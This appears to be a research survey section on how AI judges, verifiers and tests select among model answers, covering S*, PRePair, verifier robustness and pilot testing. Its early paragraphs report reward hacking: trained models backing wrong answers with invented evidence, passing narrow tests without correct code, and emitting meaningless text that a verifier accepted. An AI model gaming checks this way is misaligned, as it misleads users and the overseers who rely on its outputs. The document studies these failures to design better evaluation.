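Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. On the questions, the trained model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. On the programs, it wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people thought to try. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

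The two reward models for questions learned from different kinds of judgement, but with both, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 points. Changing the form of the feedback helped little when both forms rewarded what people found convincing. When the researchers instead trained models on correctness, the models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

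A factual check helps because an answer can't pass it just by sounding confident. In the formatting experiment, a program that searches for a required keyword would reach the same verdict however assertive the answer sounded. But a check catches only the errors it tests for. The two simple tests for each program were also factual checks, and the model learned to pass them without learning to write correct programs.

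### When a model exploits the check

Checking an answer against an answer key still requires a verifier to decide whether the two match. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies two kinds of verifier for mathematics. Rule-based verifiers apply fixed rules for when two expressions are equal, while model-based verifiers are language models that read the answer and the key. Both kinds use pointwise judgement with a reference, because they judge one answer at a time against the key.

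More than 99% of the answers that the rule-based verifiers accepted were correct. But the verifiers also rejected about 14% of correct answers, because fixed rules can fail to recognise, for example, that "180 minutes" and "3 hours" are the same. Rejecting correct answers slows down learning, but it gives a model little to exploit, since wrong answers almost never pass. If a verifier accepts wrong answers, training can teach the model to produce them.

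The researchers then added a small language model as a verifier to recheck answers that the rules had rejected. With an ordinary model as the verifier, the model being trained averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with rules alone. To improve the verifier, the researchers trained it on examples of correct and incorrect answers. In tests on existing answers, it recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct.

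The improved verifier did worse in training. The best result was 55.6%, and after about 450 steps the rewards suddenly rose while the number of correct answers, as judged by GPT-4o, fell. The model had learned to produce meaningless text that the verifier accepted. Researchers found a similar weakness when they tested the original verifier directly, but no model had learned to exploit it during training. A judge that isn't exploited in one training run may therefore still be exploited in the next, especially by a more capable model.

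Another verifier, xVerify-3B, gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning. It was much harder to mislead in the researchers' tests, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's assessments throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more opportunity to influence the verdict. Liu and colleagues' experiment seems to suggest the opposite, because models exploited non-reasoning judges sooner than reasoning ones. But those judges had to assess the quality of open-ended answers, while xVerify-3B only had to match an answer to a key. xVerify-3B also differed from the other verifiers in size and training, so the lack of reasoning may not explain its success.

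Developers can't avoid these risks just by using strict rules. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares training with rule-based and model-based verifiers and finds that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check. Rules may be enough for a single number, but they reject more correct answers when the answer is a long expression with many equivalent forms. Developers then have more reason to rely on a model-based judge, which the model being trained can learn to mislead.

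## How can comparison be combined with a check that covers only part of the task?

Several systems use both a check and a comparison, because a judge can consider parts of a task that no test covers, and running a program can expose faults that a judge overlooks. The systems differ mainly in which step comes first, which matters because a later step can't bring back an answer that an earlier one discarded.

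### Check first, then compare

The simplest combination is to run the available tests, discard every program that fails one, and compare the rest. Suppose a model writes 16 programs and 4 are correct. The 4 correct programs pass the tests, and so do 2 wrong ones whose faults the tests miss. Even without a judge, a random pick from these 6 is right 67% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick from all 16.

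A judge then compares two of the six survivors. Of the 15 possible pairs, 6 contain two correct programs, 8 are mixed and 1 contains two wrong programs. If the judge is right in 80% of mixed pairs, the winner is correct with probability (6 + 0.8 × 8) / 15, or 83%. If the judge compared two of the original 16 programs instead, the winner would be correct with probability 37%.

The 80% is probably too high. The tests have already removed the programs with obvious faults, so the wrong ones that remain are harder to recognise. If the judge is right in only 60% of these mixed pairs, the winner is correct 72% of the time, 5 percentage points more often than a random survivor.

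Tests can also reject correct programs. In each row of the table, two wrong programs pass and the judge is right in 80% of mixed pairs.

| Correct programs written | Correct programs that pass | Random survivor is correct | Winner of one comparison is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 67% | 83% |
| 4 | 3 | 60% | 78% |
| 1 | 1 | 33% | 53% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Losing one of four correct programs causes a drop of about 5 points. If the only correct program is lost, the comparison still picks a winner from the two wrong programs that remain, and nothing in the result shows the mistake.

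Overly strict tests are common. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of a widely used set of 500 software tasks, covering the 27.6% that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject working code. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole set. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Some of its tests require details that the instructions never mention, and others let incomplete fixes pass. If every program fails the same test, it is therefore worth inspecting the test before discarding the programs.

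When there are no tests to run, a language model can filter the answers. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system in which a critic model checks each answer several times and a single rejection removes it. The main version of the theory assumes that the critic never rejects a correct answer. If it sometimes does, repeated checks remove more of the correct answers too. For example, suppose a critic rejects wrong answers 30% of the time and correct ones 5% of the time, independently on each call. After five calls, 17% of the wrong answers and 77% of the correct ones remain. After ten calls, 3% of the wrong answers and 60% of the correct ones remain.

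In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 nano wrote eight patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, and using critics and then pairwise comparison to choose among the eight raised this to 76.4%. Choosing a working patch whenever there was one would have reached 79.0%. Of the 118 tasks that the system failed, 105 had no working patch among the eight, so better judging could have solved only 13 more. These figures rely on the tests that OpenAI criticised, which may have marked some working patches as failures.

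### Compare first, to find a test

If a problem has only one right output for each input, two programs that give different outputs can't both be correct. Comparing their outputs can produce a test that nobody had written. On the window problem, for example, the correct program returns 5 for the list 5, 5 with k = 2, and the faulty one returns −1. The model that Singh and colleagues tested read these programs side by side and ranked the correct one last. Deciding whether 5 or −1 is right for a list with a single window is much easier than ranking the programs by reading them.

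Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) built this idea into a method called S* ("S star"), which works as follows.

1. The model writes 16 programs and revises each one up to twice, using the results of the public tests (the few examples that come with the problem).
2. The model writes some test inputs. S* runs every program on them and groups the programs that give the same outputs.
3. For each pair of groups, S* takes one program from each. The model reads both and writes inputs on which it expects them to differ.
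4. S* runs both programs on these inputs, and the model looks at the outputs and picks the better program.
5. S* returns a random program from the group with the most wins.

The public tests cover very little. In CodeContests, the average problem has 2 public tests and 202 hidden ones. Steps 3 and 4 extend this coverage without requiring the model to predict what a program will do, a prediction models often get wrong. The model still has to know which output is right, so it may pick the wrong program if it has misread the problem.

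The table shows success rates on 511 LiveCodeBench problems. "Revision only" means writing one program and revising it with the public tests.

| Model | One program | Majority vote | Revision only | S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9% | 46.6% | 51.7% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 47.4% | 55.9% | 59.5% | 70.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.1% | 75.8% | 70.1% | 85.7% |
| o1-mini | 76.5% | 81.6% | 79.9% | 85.3% |

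Only a small part of these gains seems to come from the comparisons. In a separate test on four models, Li and colleagues kept the revision step and the public tests but varied how they chose among the remaining programs. A random choice averaged 53.8%, a judge that compared programs by reading them averaged 55.7%, and S* averaged 57.5%. Running the programs on distinguishing inputs scored about 2 points higher than comparing them by reading alone. S* scored highest for all four models, but the researchers ran each experiment only once.

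The paper also evaluates a method in which GPT-4o mini writes complete tests, including the expected outputs. It reports an average of 53.1% and concludes that the method doesn't help. But the method's four individual results average 55.3%, which is about as good as comparison by reading.

*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, DiffCodeGen, which finds distinguishing inputs without a judge. It generates the inputs with a fuzzer, a tool that keeps altering inputs to reach new parts of a program. It then runs 18 programs on them, splits the programs into two groups by behaviour, and returns the most typical program of the larger group. DiffCodeGen did better than a version of S* without public tests on all seven models, and with GPT-4o mini it took 22 minutes, compared with 9.9 hours for S*. That version of S* beat a majority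 vote with only three of the seven models.

DiffCodeGen relies on correct programs being common. On the window problem, only one of sixteen programs was correct, so a method that selects for typical behaviour would probably miss it. S* could still find it if the model chose 5, the right output.

### Score first, then compare the leaders

With hundreds of answers, comparing every pair takes a lot of compute, and most of the comparisons would involve answers with no real chance of being chosen. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) used scores to find the leading answers and compared only those. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 answers to each question and judged each answer correct or incorrect up to 50 times. Before each judgement, it rewrote the answer as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, which made errors easier to find.

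If the three highest-scoring answers had average scores within 5 percentage points of one another and disagreed on the final result, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair. The answer that won the most pairs was chosen. Scoring 200 answers 50 times each takes 10,000 calls, while comparing the top three takes 300. The table shows how many questions each method got right.

| Benchmark | Questions | Majority vote | Scores only | Scores, then comparison |
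|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 75 | 94 | 97 |
| AIME 2024 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

On MATH, scoring alone did slightly worse than a majority vote. The three best answers averaged nearly 90%, so the scores could barely separate them, but comparing them directly could. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found the same problem with scores on GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics questions. As the number of answers grew from two to eight, the share of questions with a tie for the top score rose from 56% to 93%.

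On one AIME problem, the scores were enough to identify the correct result, 601, even though only one of the 200 answers gave it. That answer scored 98%, and the next best result scored 76%. A majority vote would have picked 1, a wrong result that 124 answers gave and that scored 36%.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the full procedure costs about $650 per question, or $200 if a first round of ten scores eliminates the weakest answers. Using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash for the judging cut the cost to $12, but the method then got 119 LiveBench Math questions right instead of 135.

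They say comparison helps because disagreements between answers show the model where to look for an error. Their comparison prompt therefore told the model to find each point where the answers differed and decide which answer was right on that point.

A benchmark in the same paper can be used to test this explanation. It pairs one correct and one wrong answer to each of a set of questions that were hard for Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge. Other models judged each answer alone and also chose between the two. From the single-answer judgements, signal detection theory predicts how accurate the choices should be if seeing both answers together doesn't help.

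| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Predicted accuracy on pairs | Measured accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 69.0% | 56% | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 77.5% | 64% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.5% | 55.5% | 64% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 75.4% | 43.5% | 73% | 80% |

Only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, did better than predicted. A fifth model, o1-preview, accepted every correct answer and rejected 68.8% of the wrong ones. Choosing by those verdicts and breaking ties at random would give 84.4% accuracy, almost the same as the 84.5% it reached by comparing answers directly. Knowing where two answers differ evidently helps only if the judge can then work out which one is right. All five models are now old, and newer ones may make better use of the differences between answers.

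Mahdavi and colleagues, who found no clear winner between scoring and comparison in their tests of proof selection, also proposed a method that reverses this order. It first narrows the field with a knockout tournament, then scores the remaining proofs repeatedly to choose among them. For one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, they cut 256 proofs to 16 and scored each of those 32 times.

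| Method for 256 proofs | Model calls for judging |
|---|---|
| Knockout to 16, then 32 scores each | 240 + 512 = 752 |
| 32 scores for every proof | 8,192 |
| Comparing all pairs | 32,640 |

In an experiment on one problem, which the researchers call preliminary, the combined method chose a correct proof half the time, while a baseline without the extra computation never did. On questions with known final answers, the method matched and sometimes beat either of its parts, and GPT-OSS-120B got every AIME 2025 problem right in all eight runs.

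Starting with a knockout takes little compute, but it risks eliminating the correct answers when they are rare. A single correct proof among 256 has to win four matches in a row to reach the last 16. Scoring the survivors at the end gives the user some warning when even the best one is poor, which a tournament alone does not.

### Judge each answer alone, then compare

PRePair, which Jeong and colleagues designed to stop attractive but wrong answers from winning comparisons, has the judge analyse each answer without seeing the other. The judge then reads both answers with both analyses and picks one. Each answer needs to be analysed only once, so comparing all pairs of 16 answers takes 136 calls instead of 120.

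The researchers also had judges write the same kind of analysis with both answers in view, to test whether separating the answers mattered. The table shows accuracy on the adversarial pairs.

| Judge | Separate scores | Plain comparison | Analyses with both in view | PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 38% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 69% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 78% | 81% |
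| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Separating the analyses removed the whole disadvantage of comparison for the two weakest judges. It made no difference for GPT-4o, and scoring remained slightly better. On ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, PRePair changed accuracy by between −3 and +1 points.

Shi and colleagues later tested PRePair with eleven open models and found a similar pattern. Accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose from 61.7% to 71.5%, while accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 74.6% to 72.6%. Both studies measured agreement with human preferences, mostly about following instructions. Neither tested whether the method works less well for code or mathematics, but it might, because a judge that has already written a favourable analysis of a faulty program may be less likely to reconsider that analysis.

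Shi and colleagues mainly study a different aid, a reference answer. GPT-4o wrote one for most of the prompts, and weaker models used it while comparing two other answers. With the researchers' own prompt and no reference, the weaker models' average accuracy over five datasets was 73.7%. It was 74.0% with an earlier prompt that included a reference but few instructions for using it. Accuracy rose to 79.1% when the models were told to check facts against the reference and judge how closely each answer matched its quality. The researchers report that references also improved pointwise scoring, so the benefit doesn't depend on comparison.

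A reference helps more when it settles more of the task. Mahdavi and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B the known final answers to hard mathematics problems, and the share of accepted solutions that had the right final answer rose from 60% to 92%. The judge only had to check whether two results matched. A reference proof helps much less, because a proof can be valid without resembling the reference, or share most of its steps and still be invalid.

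### A pilot test

Results on other tasks are a poor guide to which method will work on a new one. The kind of trial that Shah and colleagues recommend needs only a few dozen questions with known answers for a first look.

A starting set could have 40 questions that each have one correct and one wrong answer, and 20 more that have only wrong answers. The same model that will write the real answers should write these answers too. If a test suite will filter the answers in practice, the set should include only wrong answers that pass it, because those are the ones the judge will receive.

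The next step is for the same judge to assess every pair by both methods at equal cost. Comparing a pair in both orders takes two calls and scoring each answer twice takes four, though both involve reading four answers. The costs can be equalized by adding up the actual price of the text read and written, then repeating the cheaper method until the totals match.

For each method, count the mixed pairs it gets right, gets wrong and ties. Sunkaraneni and colleagues combine these counts into one number, the judge's edge over guessing. If τ is the share of ties and a is the accuracy on the remaining pairs,

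edge = (1 − τ) × (a − 0.5)

| Invented results for 40 mixed pairs | Right | Wrong | Tied | τ | a | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 20 | 4 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Comparing | 28 | 8 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

If ties are broken at random, accuracy is the edge plus 0.5, which here is 70% for scoring and 75% for comparing. But scoring makes half as many outright mistakes as comparing, which matters if a person can review the ties.

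Small edges can be useful. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues let a judge see the rest of a project's code, its edge rose from 0.04 to 0.09, and the system solved 13 more of the 500 tasks. A pilot test with 40 pairs can't detect a difference of that size. If exactly one of the two methods is right on 30% of pairs, a 10-point gap in accuracy needs about 120 pairs to reach twice its standard error.

The 20 questions with only wrong answers measure false acceptance. The evaluator chooses a pass mark using other questions, then counts how often the best-rated answer to these 20 exceeds it. For this test, the comparing judge needs side-by-side scores or permission to reject both answers. The evaluator also counts the correct answers that the pass mark rejects, since a judge that rejects everything never accepts a wrong answer. A judge with no false acceptances in 20 questions could still have a true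 false acceptance rate as high as 14%, so anyone who plans to use answers without further review needs a much larger sample.
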